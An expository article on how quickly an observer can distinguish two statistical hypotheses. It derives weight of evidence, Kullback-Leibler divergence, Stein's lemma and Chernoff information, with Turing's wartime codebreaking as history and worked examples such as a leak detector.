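# How fast can an observer tell two hypotheses apart? Kullback-Leibler divergence, Chernoff information and the speed of learning

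## Two hypotheses and a running total of evidence

Binary hypothesis testing means deciding, from noisy observations, which of two statements is true. For example, a doctor chooses between two diagnoses, a radar operator decides whether a blip is an aircraft, and a shopkeeper judges whether demand for a new product is high or low. Statisticians, information theorists and economists have studied the problem, largely with the same mathematics.

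An observer who can collect informative observations forever will almost certainly reach the right answer, but the time this takes varies. If the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the probability of a mistake falls exponentially, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence and the Chernoff information determine how fast. Both can be derived from a running total of evidence, to which each new observation adds a number.

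### The set-up

Exactly one of two hypotheses, P and Q, is true. In each period the observer receives one observation, which economists call a signal. A signal x has probability P(x) under P and Q(x) under Q. The observer knows both distributions but not which hypothesis is true. Given the true hypothesis, the signals are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn from the same distribution regardless of earlier signals.

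Two examples will recur. The *strong signal* takes two values, one pointing to P and one pointing to Q, and it points to the true hypothesis with probability 0.75. The *weak signal* works the same way but points to the true hypothesis with probability 0.525.

*Rational Groupthink* (Harel, Mossel and colleagues, 2014), an economic study of people who learn from their own signals and each other's actions, uses this set-up and adds a condition called mutual absolute continuity, which means that any event with positive probability under one hypothesis also has positive probability under the other. No single observation can then settle which hypothesis is true. Both example signals satisfy the condition, since a signal favoring P can still occur when Q is true.

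A codebreaking problem from the Second World War fails this condition. In *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a wartime paper that stayed secret until 2012, Turing (2015) imagined three intercepted messages, each with V as its 17th letter and G as its 18th, and asked whether the cipher has a rule that always puts those letters there. One further message with any other pair in those places would disprove the rule, because such a message has probability zero under it. Problems like this can end in a single period, so a speed of learning means little for them.

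### Bayes' rule in odds form

The *odds* of P are the probability of P divided by the probability of Q. Bayes' rule gives the probability of P after signal x as the prior probability of P times P(x), divided by the overall probability of x. The same formula holds for Q, with the same divisor. Dividing one by the other makes the divisor cancel:

odds of P after x = odds of P before x × P(x)/Q(x)

The last factor is the *likelihood ratio* of the signal. For a strong signal, it is 0.75/0.25 = 3 if the signal points to P and 1/3 if it points to Q. For a weak signal, it is 0.525/0.475, about 1.105, if the signal points to P and the reciprocal, about 0.905, if it points to Q.

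Turing called this formula the factor principle and applied it to the three messages. He put the prior odds of the rule at about 1 to 5,000,000, by a mixture of guesswork and judgment. There are 676 ordered pairs of letters, so each message with VG in the right place multiplies the odds by 676. Three such messages raise the odds to about 60 to 1 in favour. Turing then warned that the argument was "to some extent fallacious", since it considered only two possibilities and left out others. VG might have been the fixed pair for that day alone, or it might have stood for a common pair such as TH. Any calculation of this kind has the same limitation, because a likelihood ratio only compares P with Q and can heavily favour P when both are false. The theory of rates avoids this problem by assuming that one of the two is true.

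### Adding instead of multiplying

Independent signals multiply the odds again and again, so it is natural to take logarithms. The *log-likelihood ratio* of a signal is ℓ = ln(P(x)/Q(x)), where ln is the natural logarithm. If L(t) stands for the logarithm of the odds after t periods, then

L(t) = L(0) + ℓ(1) + ℓ(2) + … + ℓ(t)

The statistician I. J. Good, Turing's wartime assistant, stated the rule in his survey *Weight of Evidence* as "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence = final log-odds". A positive total favours P, a negative total favours Q, and zero means even odds.

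The unit of evidence depends on the base of the logarithm. Natural logarithms give the *nat*. A strong signal adds or subtracts 1.099 nats and a weak one 0.100, so a surplus of eleven weak signals matches one strong signal. Turing preferred base 10 and counted in *decibans*, tenths of a power of ten. One nat is about 4.3 decibans. According to *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (Good, 1979), the smallest change in the weight of evidence that human intuition can register is about a deciban or half a deciban. A weak signal carries 0.43 of a deciban, just below that threshold, so a person who saw only one would hardly feel it as evidence.

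Given the true hypothesis, the steps ℓ(1), ℓ(2) and so on are i.i.d., so the running total is a *random walk*. With the strong signal and P true, the total goes up by 1.099 with probability 0.75 and down by 1.099 with probability 0.25 in every period. If Q is true, the probabilities are swapped. On average the walk moves towards the true hypothesis, though single steps can go the other way. When P is true, its average step is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of P from Q.

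Using logarithms saves labour, and it also reveals learning that the average likelihood ratio hides. Turing noticed that the expected likelihood ratio in favour of a false hypothesis is exactly 1. Suppose Q is true and the signal is strong. The odds of P treble with probability 0.25 and fall to a third with probability 0.75, so the expected ratio is 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 1. The odds of P fall in three periods out of four, but rare runs of misleading signals raise them enough to keep their average unchanged. The average logarithm of the ratio is negative, so by the law of large numbers the running total falls at a steady rate in the long run.

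### Five observations by hand

Suppose the observer starts at even odds and receives five strong signals, which point to P, P, Q, P and P.

| Period | Signal points to | Step (nats) | Running total | Odds of P | Probability of P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | – | – | 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.500 |
| 1 | P | +1.099 | 1.099 | 3 to 1 | 0.750 |
| 2 | P | +1.099 | 2.197 | 9 to 1 | 0.900 |
| 3 | Q | −1.099 | 1.099 | 3 to 1 | 0.750 |
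| 4 | P | +1.099 | 2.197 | 9 to 1 | 0.900 |
| 5 | P | +1.099 | 3.296 | 27 to 1 | 0.964 |

A total L corresponds to odds of e^L, and the probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds. Here the odds are 27, so the probability is 27/28, or 0.964. Direct calculation gives the same odds, since the sequence has probability 0.75⁴ × 0.25 = 0.0791 under P and 0.25⁴ × 0.75 = 0.00293 under Q, a ratio of 27. The contrary signal in period 3 exactly canceled the signal before it, and it would have lowered the total by the same amount in any other period.

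The same five signals from the weak source would leave the total at 0.300 and the probability of P at 0.574. With the strong source, an observer who began at 9 to 1 against P would start at −2.197 and end at 1.099, with a probability of 0.75 for P. That prior lowers the total by the equivalent of two strong signals, however long the observations continue.

### Two kinds of mistake, and what a rate is

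Harel and colleagues call an action a mistake if it does not suit the true hypothesis, even if it was the best choice given the observer's information. The observer can mistakenly choose Q when P is true, or P when Q is true. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, compared these mistakes to convicting an innocent man and acquitting a guilty one. Which is worse depends on the penalty and on the danger to the public. They left that judgment to the investigator and used mathematics only to find how to control the two risks.

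With a given amount of data, reducing the risk of one error increases the risk of the other, but more data can reduce both. An observer who sees five strong signals and sides with the majority has a 10.4% chance of a mistake whichever hypothesis is true. If the observer instead chooses Q only when at least four of the five signals favor it, the chance of wrongly choosing Q falls to 1.6%, while the chance of wrongly choosing P rises to 36.7%.

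An error probability *falls exponentially at rate r* if it is roughly exp(−rt) after t periods. At a rate of 0.1, the probability falls by a factor of ten every 23 periods; at a rate of 0.2, it takes half as many. More precisely, the probability equals exp(−rt + o(t)), where o(t) is any quantity that becomes negligible compared with t, so minus the logarithm of the probability, divided by t, tends to r. Multiplying the exponential by a constant does not change the rate, because the constant's logarithm stays the same while t grows. This is why Harel and colleagues find that the long-run rate for a single observer depends only on the distributions of the signals, not on the prior or the payoffs.

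A rate is simple, but it describes the long run and can mislead about the first few periods. For the observer who sides with the majority of strong signals, minus the logarithm of the error probability, divided by t, is 0.45 after five periods and 0.38 after seven. It keeps falling for a long time before leveling off at the Chernoff information, the best rate that any rule can achieve for the overall probability of a mistake.

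### Why the total is all the observer needs

The Neyman-Pearson lemma shows that an observer gains nothing by attending to the order of the signals, or to runs and streaks. Among all rules that hold the probability of choosing Q when P is true to a tolerable level, the one with the smallest probability of choosing P when Q is true is a likelihood-ratio test. This test chooses Q when the probability of the whole record under P, divided by its probability under Q, is at or below some constant k. The logarithm of that ratio is the sum of the steps, so the test compares the running total with a threshold.

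The five strong signals show why it holds. There are 32 possible sequences, and a rule is a list of those after which the observer chooses Q. Each sequence on the list has a cost, its probability under P, and a benefit, its probability under Q. Compare two lists:

- choose Q if at least four of the five signals point to Q;
- choose Q if the first three signals all point to Q.

When P is true, both lists lead to the wrong choice with the same probability, 16/1024, or 1.6%. But when Q is true, the list based on all five signals leads to the right choice 63.3% of the time, and the list based on the first three only 42.2%. The first-three list does worse because it includes the sequence Q, Q, Q, P, P, which has probability 9/1024 under P and 27/1024 under Q. The five-signal list instead includes the three sequences whose only signal for P arrives in period 1, 2 or 3. Together these also have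 probability 9/1024 under P, but each has probability 81/1024 under Q. The best list contains the sequences with the highest probability under Q relative to their probability under P, which is the likelihood ratio of Q over P.

Neyman and Pearson's general proof makes the same exchange. Take the likelihood-ratio list and any rival with the same cost, and strike out whatever they share. What remains on each side costs the same. Every outcome left on the likelihood-ratio list brings at least 1/k units of benefit per unit of cost, and every outcome left on the rival's brings less, so the rival cannot come out ahead. (Where signals are discrete, as here, no list may cost exactly the chosen amount, and the observer then has to toss a coin at the threshold.)

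The Bayesian argument for using the running total is shorter. Whatever the observer stands to gain or lose, the best action depends on the data only through the posterior probability, which L(t) determines once the prior is given. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the court should convict only when the odds of guilt exceed 10 to 1, a log-odds of 2.303 nats. Starting from even odds, a surplus of two strong signals gives 2.197 nats, slightly too little to convict, and a surplus of three is enough. With more than two actions, each is best over its own interval of the running total.

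Neyman and Pearson doubted the value of using prior probabilities in tests, while Turing and Good based their method on them. When each hypothesis fixes the probability of every observation, as P and Q do, both camps use the same running total and disagree about where to put the threshold.

### Where the ideas came from

Good traced the use of the logarithm of the odds ratio as a measure of evidence to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who wrote of the "weight of evidence" in 1878. Turing arrived at it independently in 1940 or 1941, while working to break the German navy's Enigma cipher at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. His procedure, Banburismus, was named after the town of Banbury, which supplied the printed sheets for the scores. Zabell (2023) explains in *The Secret Life of I. J. Good* that the procedure identified the right-most of the machine's three wheels,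 which could cut the possible wheel orders from 336 to 42. Turing added up decibans as the evidence came in, so his test was sequential, with no fixed number of observations. He also calculated the expected weight of evidence in advance, to judge whether the procedure would be worthwhile.

None of this could appear in print at the time. The statisticians Abraham Wald and George Barnard separately developed sequential tests, also for wartime use, and Wald published his theory in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). Good's book, *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950), credited Turing with the units of evidence but did not mention the codebreaking.

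The average step of the walk is now named after Kullback and Leibler, whose *On information and sufficiency* (1951) extended Claude Shannon's definition of information to general probability distributions. Solomon Kullback was also a cryptanalyst who had spent the war in the US Army's Signal Intelligence Service, and Good recalled that he used expected weight of evidence intensively.

A year later Chernoff (1952), in *A Measure of Asymptotic Efficiency for Tests of a Hypothesis*, studied tests that compare a sum of independent observations with a threshold, including the likelihood-ratio test. He showed that the probability of the sum falling on the wrong side of the threshold behaves roughly like mⁿ after n observations, where m is a number below 1 computed from the distribution of a single observation. Since mⁿ = exp(−rn) with r = −ln m, this probability shrinks exponentially at rate r.

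## Kullback-Leibler divergence as the average speed of evidence

When P is true, the running total of evidence climbs, with setbacks, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence of P from Q is its average gain per period. For a signal with finitely many possible values,

D(P||Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

where the sum runs over every value x. The logarithm is the step that x adds to the total, and P(x) is the share of periods in which x turns up when P is true. For signals that vary continuously, such as a measured length, densities replace the probabilities and an integral replaces the sum.

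The average step of a random walk is its *drift*. If Q is true, x occurs with frequency Q(x) instead, and the drift is −D(Q||P), so the total falls by D(Q||P) nats per period on average. The average speed of evidence therefore depends on which hypothesis is true, and the two speeds can differ greatly.

Kullback and Leibler introduced the measure for discrimination, the problem of telling two statistical populations apart. Its other names include "information for discrimination" and "directed divergence" (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures*). Physicists mostly call it relative entropy, as Landsman (2026) does in *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy*.

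### The strong signal, the weak signal and the normal distribution

The strong signal's steps are 1.099 nats and go in the right direction three times out of four, so its divergence is (0.75 − 0.25) × 1.099 = 0.549 nats per period. The weak signal's steps are only 0.100 nats, and the right direction is five percentage points more likely than the wrong one, so its divergence is 0.05 × 0.100 = 0.0050 nats per period. Both divergences stay the same if P and Q are swapped.

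Evidence from the strong source thus arrives about 110 times as fast, although its advantage over a coin toss is only ten times as large (25 percentage points against 2.5). If a signal matches the truth with probability ½ + a, its divergence is

2a · ln((½ + a)/(½ − a)).

The factor 2a is the surplus of right signals over wrong ones, and the logarithm is the weight of each signal. When a is small, both are roughly proportional to a, so the divergence is close to 8a². Halving the source's advantage a therefore cuts the observer's speed of learning to about a quarter.

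Measurements with normally distributed noise follow the same pattern. Suppose the readings have standard deviation σ and a mean of m₁ under P and m₀ under Q. A reading x then contributes a step of (m₁ − m₀)(x − (m₁ + m₀)/2)/σ², which is positive if x lies on m₁'s side of the midpoint. When P is true the readings average m₁, and the average step is

D(P||Q) = (m₁ − m₀)²/(2σ²).

This divergence is also the same in both orders. Means one standard deviation apart give 0.5 nats per reading, slightly less than a strong signal, and means a tenth of a standard deviation apart give 0.005 nats, the same as a weak signal.

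### Evidence never drifts the wrong way

D(P||Q) is never negative, and it is zero only if P and Q are the same distribution. Turing noticed that the average of Q(x)/P(x) is 1 when P is true. Because the graph of the logarithm bends downward, the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality). The average of ln(Q(x)/P(x)), which is −D(P||Q), is therefore at most ln 1 = 0. Equality requires the ratio to be constant, so it must equal 1 for every x.

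Polyanskiy and Wu's textbook *Information Theory* (2023) derives many other inequalities from this one. The inequality also applies to forecasting. Suppose a forecaster announces probabilities for the next signal, and the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the signal that occurs. Using Q when P is true raises the average penalty per period by D(P||Q) compared with using P. Because D(P||Q) is never negative, no false hypothesis can beat the true one in the long run.

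### Independent observations add up

Let D[X] stand for the divergence between the distributions that an observation X has under P and under Q. For two observations X and Y, the *chain rule* is

D[X, Y] = D[X] + (the average, over X, of the divergence of Y given X).

The chain rule holds because the probability of a pair is the probability of x times the probability of y given x. The log-likelihood ratio of the pair is therefore a sum of two terms, and its average is the sum of their averages. If the observations are independent, the second term, the divergence of Y given X, is D[Y]. Over t i.i.d. observations, the total divergence is t times D(P||Q). For example, five strong signals give 2.747 nats on average.

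Without independence, the sum of the separate divergences can be too large or too small. If Y is a copy of X, the pair carries no more evidence than X alone, so the sum counts the same evidence twice. The sum is too small when two coins are each fair under both hypotheses but fall independently under Q and match three times out of four under P. Each coin alone has a divergence of zero, but the pair has a divergence of 0.131 nats.

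### Processing cannot create evidence

Observers usually lose some of what they see by rounding readings, counting signals, dropping records or relying on someone else's summary. Let Y be the result of any such processing of the data X, random or not, provided that the procedure is the same under both hypotheses. The *data-processing inequality* is D[Y] ≤ D[X].

The proof applies the chain rule to the pair X and Y in both orders. Starting with X gives D[X, Y] = D[X], since Y depends on X in the same way under both hypotheses and adds nothing. Starting with Y gives D[X, Y] = D[Y] plus the average divergence of X given Y. The two results must agree, so

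D[Y] = D[X] − (the average divergence of X given Y).

The subtracted term cannot be negative, which proves the inequality. It is exactly the evidence lost by keeping only the summary, meaning the evidence that remains in the data for someone who already knows the summary. Ghurye (1968), in *Information and Sufficient Sub-fields*, established this equality in a general form, extending results of Kullback and Leibler. Luccioli (2024), in *Formalizing information theory in Lean 4*, worked on divergences and the data-processing inequality in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

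Suppose an assistant receives two strong signals and reports only whether both point to P. The two signals carry 1.099 nats on average when P is true. The report "both" has probability 9/16 under P and 1/16 under Q, and the report "not both" has probabilities 7/16 and 15/16, so the report carries only 0.903 nats on average. It loses 0.196 nats because it doesn't distinguish one contrary signal from two. Reporting the number of signals for P would lose nothing. Polyanskiy and Wu show that a summary keeps all the divergence exactly when it is *sufficient*, meaning that it preserves everything the data reveal about which hypothesis is true. The running total is sufficient.

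Random garbling destroys more evidence. If a messenger passes on a strong signal but reverses it 45% of the time, the report matches the truth with probability 0.75 × 0.55 + 0.25 × 0.45 = 0.525. The report then carries only as much evidence as the weak signal, 99% less than the strong one.

A decision is also a summary, with two possible values. If a test chooses P with probability a when P is true and with probability b when Q is true, then after t observations

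a · ln(a/b) + (1 − a) · ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) ≤ t · D(P||Q).

An observer who sides with the majority of five strong signals has a = 0.896 and b = 0.104. The left side of the inequality is then 1.71 and the right side is 2.75, so reducing the signals to a verdict discards over a third of the evidence. For any given a, the inequality sets a lower bound on b that applies to every test.

### The typical speed of the posterior

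Suppose that P is true. By the law of large numbers, L(t)/t approaches D(P||Q), whatever the prior. The posterior odds of the false hypothesis are exp(−L(t)), so they behave like

exp(−D(P||Q) · t + o(t)).

With the strong signal, the odds of Q typically fall to 0.577 times their previous value each period. After 20 periods, 15 signals typically point to P and 5 to Q, a surplus of ten, so an observer who began at even odds considers P 59,049 times as likely as Q. Twenty weak signals typically bring the odds to 1.1 to 1 in favor of P. The weak source needs about 2,200 periods to provide as much evidence as the strong one does in 20.

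The total evidence can vary widely around its mean. One step with the strong signal has a standard deviation of 0.951 nats, so after 20 periods the total has a mean of 10.99 nats and a standard deviation of 4.25, and neither odds of a thousand to one nor odds of a million to one would be unusual. But the mean grows in proportion to t, while the standard deviation grows only in proportion to the square root of t. The mean catches up with the standard deviation after three periods with the strong signal and after about 400 with the weak one. Until then, an observer's total depends more on luck than on which hypothesis is true.

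The probability of a mistake falls more slowly than the typical odds, at a rate called the Chernoff information. Mistakes come from the unusual runs in which the total evidence favors the wrong hypothesis.

### Stein's lemma

However, the probability of one kind of mistake can fall at rate D(P||Q) when the observer cares much more about avoiding that mistake than the other. Polyanskiy and Wu give the example of a radio receiver that must decide whether it has picked up noise or a packet of data. Mistaking noise for a packet wastes some computation, while mistaking a packet for noise loses the packet. The designer can accept a fixed chance of wasted computation and use every further observation to reduce the chance of losing a packet.

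Let P be the hypothesis that the observer may wrongly reject with some tolerated probability ε, strictly between 0 and 1. Among all tests that use t i.i.d. observations and choose Q with probability at most ε when P is true, let β(t) be the smallest achievable probability of choosing P when Q is true. *Stein's lemma* is the statement that

−(1/t) · ln β(t) → D(P||Q) as t grows, for every such ε.

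D(P||Q) is the rate at which the chance of error when Q is true falls, provided the chance of error when P is true only has to stay within the tolerance ε. In the receiver example, P is noise and Q is a packet. If the observer instead holds the chance of wrongly choosing P at ε, the chance of wrongly choosing Q falls at rate D(Q||P).

The result is named after the statistician Charles Stein, who never published it. Chernoff wrote up Stein's analysis in 1956, according to *On Hypothesis Testing via a Tunable Loss* (Kamatsuka, 2022).

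### The proof: counting under P what happens under Q

The difficulty is that β(t) is the probability of a rare event under Q, while the law of large numbers describes what is common. A *change of measure* gets around this. Let S be the running total without the prior, ℓ(1) + … + ℓ(t). For any record of signals, the probability under Q equals the probability under P times the inverse likelihood ratio, exp(−S). Summing over the records in an event E gives

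Q(E) = the average under P of exp(−S), counting only records in E.

For the five strong signals in the earlier table, exp(−S) is 1/27. Multiplying their probability under P, 0.0791, by 1/27 gives their probability under Q, 0.00293.

**The rate can reach D(P||Q).** Let D = D(P||Q), and suppose the observer chooses P whenever S ≥ t(D − δ), for some small δ > 0. When P is true, S/t approaches D, so the probability of missing this threshold goes to zero and eventually drops below ε. When Q is true, the probability of reaching the threshold is the average under P of exp(−S), with records below the threshold counted as zero. This average is at most exp(−t(D − δ)), because S is at least t(D − δ) in every record that contributes. The error under Q thus falls at a rate of at least D − δ, and δ can be arbitrarily small.

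**The rate cannot exceed D(P||Q).** Take any test that meets the tolerance, and let A be the set of records after which it chooses P. Under P, this set has probability at least 1 − ε. Under P the total also stays below t(D + δ) with probability close to 1, by the law of large numbers. Hence, once t is large, the records that are in A and also have S ≤ t(D + δ) make up a probability of at least (1 − ε)/2 under P. Each of them keeps at least a fraction exp(−t(D + δ)) of its probability when Q replaces P. Therefore

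Q(A) ≥ ((1 − ε)/2) · exp(−t(D + δ)).

When we take logarithms and divide by t, the contribution of the constant (1 − ε)/2 vanishes in the limit, so the rate is at most D + δ. Since δ is arbitrary, the rate is at most D.

Kamatsuka proves that the rate can be reached by using a test that chooses P only if S/t lies within a narrow band around D, and so chooses Q even when the evidence for P is stronger than expected. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, this is not the best test, but its error still falls at the best exponential rate because values far above the band are rare under either hypothesis. In the same paper, Kamatsuka replaces the usual all-or-nothing penalty for a mistake with a family of graded penalties for tests that may randomize, and finds the same rate for all of them.

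### The size of the tolerance does not matter

An observer who tolerates wrongly rejecting P more often cannot make the other error fall faster in the long run. The limit on its rate is D for every tolerance ε below 100%. This is the *strong converse*, and the proof above establishes it using the fact that nearly all the probability lies close to the average of the running total. The data-processing inequality uses only the average itself and gives the *weak converse*, which limits the long-run rate to D/(1 − ε). That bound is twice D for a tolerance of 50% and twenty times D for 95%.

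The limit takes a while to assert itself. With 100 strong signals, the best test that does not toss a coin at its threshold does the following:

| Tolerated chance of choosing Q when P is true | Signals for P needed to choose P | Chance of choosing P when Q is true | Rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 68 | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.43 |
| 50% | 75 | 1.4 × 10⁻²⁵ | 0.57 |
| 95% | 82 | 8.0 × 10⁻³³ | 0.74 |

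After 100 observations, the tolerance still changes the error by a factor of more than 10¹³ between the top row and the bottom. But the rates approach 0.549 as t grows, with a gap that shrinks roughly as 1/√t, and a more generous tolerance saves a smaller and smaller fraction of the observations. At 10,000 observations, the rates lie between about 0.53 and 0.57.

Stein's lemma as stated needs two fully specified distributions. *A doubly composite Chernoff-Stein lemma and its applications* (Lami, 2025) treats the case where each hypothesis is a set of distributions and the observer must guard against the worst member of each. Adding mixtures of the distributions in a set leaves the best rate unchanged, since a mixture is never harder to handle than its worst component.

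### When the two orders differ

The order of P and Q makes no difference for the strong and weak signals, but it does for a leak detector. Suppose the detector rings in 10% of periods if there is a leak (P) and in one period in a million if there is none (Q). A ring adds ln(100,000) = 11.5 nats in favor of a leak. A silent period subtracts only 0.105 nats, since silence is nearly as likely with a leak as without.

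- If there is a leak, the average step is 0.1 × 11.513 − 0.9 × 0.105, so D(P||Q) = 1.056.
- If there is no leak, almost every period is silent and the total creeps down, so D(Q||P) = 0.105.

Evidence therefore accumulates ten times as fast when there is a leak as when there is none. With a leak, the total falls slightly for a while and then jumps. Without one, the odds of a leak fall by about 10% per period, and no single period provides much evidence.

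By Stein's lemma, which of the two numbers applies depends on which error the operator keeps within a fixed tolerance. Suppose the operator watches for 66 periods and, to avoid missing leaks, declares a leak after a single ring. The operator misses a leak only if the detector stays silent throughout, which has probability 0.9⁶⁶, or about 0.1%. A false alarm has probability 66 in a million. With further watching, the probability of missing a leak falls exponentially at rate 0.105 per period, and no test that keeps false alarms within a fixed tolerance can reduce it faster in the long run.

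If instead a false alarm would be disastrous, say because it shuts down a plant, the operator can tolerate missing up to 5% of leaks and demand at least three rings. This misses 3.3% of leaks, and the chance of a false alarm falls to about 5 in 10¹⁴. The long-run rate is now D(P||Q) = 1.056. (After 66 periods the operator is still well short of it, with a rate so far of 0.47, because the tolerance forces the threshold far below the expected number of rings.)

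As Tulsiani (2025) explains in *Information and Coding Theory*, the threshold on the average step controls this trade-off. Raising it towards D(P||Q) brings the decay rate of the probability of wrongly choosing P up towards D(P||Q), while the decay rate for wrongly choosing Q falls to zero. Lowering it towards −D(Q||P) brings the decay rate for wrongly choosing Q up towards D(Q||P), while the rate for wrongly choosing P falls to zero.

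The two divergences can differ even more. If P and Q are normal distributions with the same mean but standard deviations of 10 and 1, D(P||Q) is 47.2 and D(Q||P) is 1.8, because readings that are ordinary for the wide distribution are almost impossible for the narrow one. Polyanskiy and Wu take the extreme case, in which P is a fair coin and Q is a coin that always lands heads. Under P, the first tail rules out Q, and D(P||Q) is infinite. Under Q, every toss lands heads and adds ln 2 = 0.693 nats of evidence, so the observer grows surer but is never certain. The divergence can also be infinite when neither hypothesis rules out any outcome. The Cauchy distribution, whose extreme values are far more common than those of a normal distribution, has an infinite divergence from the normal, although both give positive probability to every interval. When the divergence is infinite, Stein's lemma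 still holds, and the error falls faster than any exponential.

These rates hold when the tolerance for one error is fixed. If that tolerance must instead shrink like exp(−rt), the best rate for the other error drops as r rises, according to a theorem of the statistician Wassily Hoeffding that Landsman presents alongside Stein's. Once r exceeds D(Q||P), the probability of choosing P when Q is true tends to 1.

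The leak detector shows why. Suppose a regulator demands that the chance of missing a leak be at most exp(−0.11t). When there is a leak, t silent periods have probability 0.9ᵗ, or exp(−0.1054t), which exceeds this limit. The operator therefore cannot always declare the plant safe after unbroken silence. They can do so only at random, with a probability so small when t is large that they raise the alarm almost every time.

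## Chernoff information as the rate at which mistakes disappear

Stein's lemma suits an observer who can put up with a fixed chance of one error. A doctor choosing between two diagnoses usually cares about both errors and wants the overall probability of a mistake to be as small as possible. That probability is a weighted average of the two error probabilities, with the priors of P and Q as weights. With t i.i.d. observations, the best rate at which it can fall is the *Chernoff information*,

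C(P,Q) = −min ln Z(s), where Z(s) = Σ P(x)^s · Q(x)^(1−s),

and the minimum runs over all s from 0 to 1. Z(s) measures how much the two distributions overlap. It equals 1 for every s if P and Q are the same, and it shrinks as they move apart.

For the strong signal, Z is smallest at s = ½, where Z = 2 × √(0.75 × 0.25) = 0.866, so C = 0.144. In the long run, each further strong signal cuts the probability of a mistake by about 13%, although it typically cuts the odds of the false hypothesis by 42%.

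### An upper bound on the probability of a mistake

Let π be the prior probability of P. The observer makes the fewest mistakes by choosing the hypothesis with the higher posterior probability. For a record r of t signals, this means comparing π · P(r) with (1 − π) · Q(r). Choosing the hypothesis with the larger number leaves the smaller number as the chance of a mistake, so

probability of a mistake = Σ min(π · P(r), (1 − π) · Q(r)),

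where the sum runs over all records.

A weighted geometric mean of two positive numbers lies between them, so min(a, b) ≤ a^s · b^(1−s) for every s from 0 to 1. Applying this to each record gives

probability of a mistake ≤ π^s · (1 − π)^(1−s) · Σ P(r)^s · Q(r)^(1−s).

Since the signals are independent, the probability of a record is a product over periods, and the sum over records splits into t identical factors, each equal to Z(s). The factor containing π is at most 1. The inequality holds for every s, so the observer can use the s that makes Z smallest:

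probability of a mistake ≤ exp(−C · t).

This bound holds after any number of periods. With even prior odds and strong signals, the factor containing π is ½ and the bound is ½ × 0.866ᵗ. After 20 periods, the bound is 2.8% and the exact probability of a mistake is 0.89%.

### The distribution halfway between P and Q

No rule can achieve a faster rate than C. The proof uses a third distribution, which lies between P and Q. For each s, the *tilted distribution* is

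M(x) = P(x)^s · Q(x)^(1−s) / Z(s),

where dividing by Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. At s = 1 it is P, at s = 0 it is Q, and in between it blends the two.

The slope of ln Z(s) is the average step of the running total, ln(P(x)/Q(x)), when signals come from M. The second derivative of ln Z(s) is the variance of that step, so the graph bends upward. The graph is at 0 when s = 0, with slope −D(Q||P), and returns to 0 when s = 1, with slope D(P||Q), so it has a single lowest point in between. The blend that matters is the one at this point, where the average step is zero, so the total does not drift toward either hypothesis.

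Write a for the average step under M. Taking logarithms in the definition of M and averaging gives

D(M||P) = −ln Z(s) − (1 − s) · a and D(M||Q) = −ln Z(s) + s · a.

At the lowest point, a = 0 and both divergences equal C, so this M is equally far from P and Q.

For the lower bound, suppose for a moment that the signals came from M. By the law of large numbers, the averages over t periods of ln(M(x)/P(x)) and ln(M(x)/Q(x)) would both approach C. Take the records in which both averages are at most C + δ, for some small δ > 0. Once t is large, these records have a total probability of at least ½ under M. Each keeps at least a fraction exp(−t(C + δ)) of that probability when P replaces M, and also when Q replaces M. Whatever the observer decides after such a record, the decision is wrong under one of the two hypotheses. The probability of a mistake is therefore at least

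½ · (the smaller of π and 1 − π) · exp(−t(C + δ)).

The constants do not affect the rate and δ is arbitrary, so the rate is at most C.

### The likeliest way to be fooled

The tilted distribution also describes what the data look like when the observer chooses the wrong hypothesis. Let F be the frequencies of the signals in a record. A textbook chapter, *Information Theory and Statistics*, shows that the running total after t periods, excluding the prior, is t · (D(F||Q) − D(F||P)). An observer with even prior odds therefore chooses the hypothesis from which F diverges less. According to *On the Chernoff bound for efficiency of quantum hypothesis testing*, Hoeffding proved that dividing the possible frequencies this way is optimal.

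When P is true, a mistake requires frequencies at least as close to Q as to P. By *Sanov's theorem*, the probability that F lands in a given region falls exponentially with the number of observations, at a rate equal to the smallest value of D(F||P) in that region. In the region where mistakes happen, the point nearest to P is M, which is equally far from both hypotheses. Frequencies deeper inside the region are exponentially rarer, so in the long run nearly all mistakes come from records that look like samples from M.

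For the strong signal, M is a fair coin. An observer who mistakes P for Q has usually seen about half the signals point each way, whereas in a typical sample from Q, three quarters would point to Q. After 20 strong signals, nine in ten mistakes occur in runs with exactly 10 or 11 misleading signals, so mistaken observers are seldom very sure of themselves. More than half of all mistakes occur with 10 misleading signals, when the odds are even and the observer has to choose at random. Another third occur with 11, when the odds are 9 to 1 for the false hypothesis.

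The textbook chapter gives an example from baseball. Suppose batting averages have a mean of 260 in the major leagues and 240 in the minor leagues, with a standard deviation of 15 in both. A group of 100 players from one league averages more than 250, so an observer concludes that they are major leaguers, when they are minor leaguers. The batting averages in such a group are close to normally distributed, with mean 250 and standard deviation 15, rather than a mixture of the two leagues, so the observer cannot detect the mistake from the shape of the data.

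For the leak detector, M is a detector that rings in about 0.9% of periods, or once in 110, the frequency at which the evidence from rings and silences cancels. The Chernoff information is 0.074, lower than both divergences (1.056 and 0.105). If the operator always sounds the alarm after a single ring, the chance of a false alarm grows with every period of watching. To make the chances of both errors fall toward zero, the operator must require more rings as time passes, which makes the chance of missing a leak fall more slowly.

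### Closed forms

For a symmetric binary signal that matches the truth with probability p, the best s is ½ by symmetry, and

C = −ln(2√(p(1 − p))).

| p | D | C | D/C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.525 | 0.0050 | 0.00125 | 4.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.081 | 0.020 | 3.97 |
| 0.75 | 0.549 | 0.144 | 3.82 |
| 0.9 | 1.758 | 0.511 | 3.44 |
| 0.99 | 4.503 | 1.614 | 2.79 |

For normal distributions with means m₁ and m₀ and the same standard deviation σ, ln Z(s) is exactly −s(1 − s) · D, a parabola whose lowest point is at s = ½. Hence

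C = (m₁ − m₀)²/(8σ²) = D/4,

however far apart the means are. The tilted distribution is normal with the same standard deviation, centered on the midpoint.

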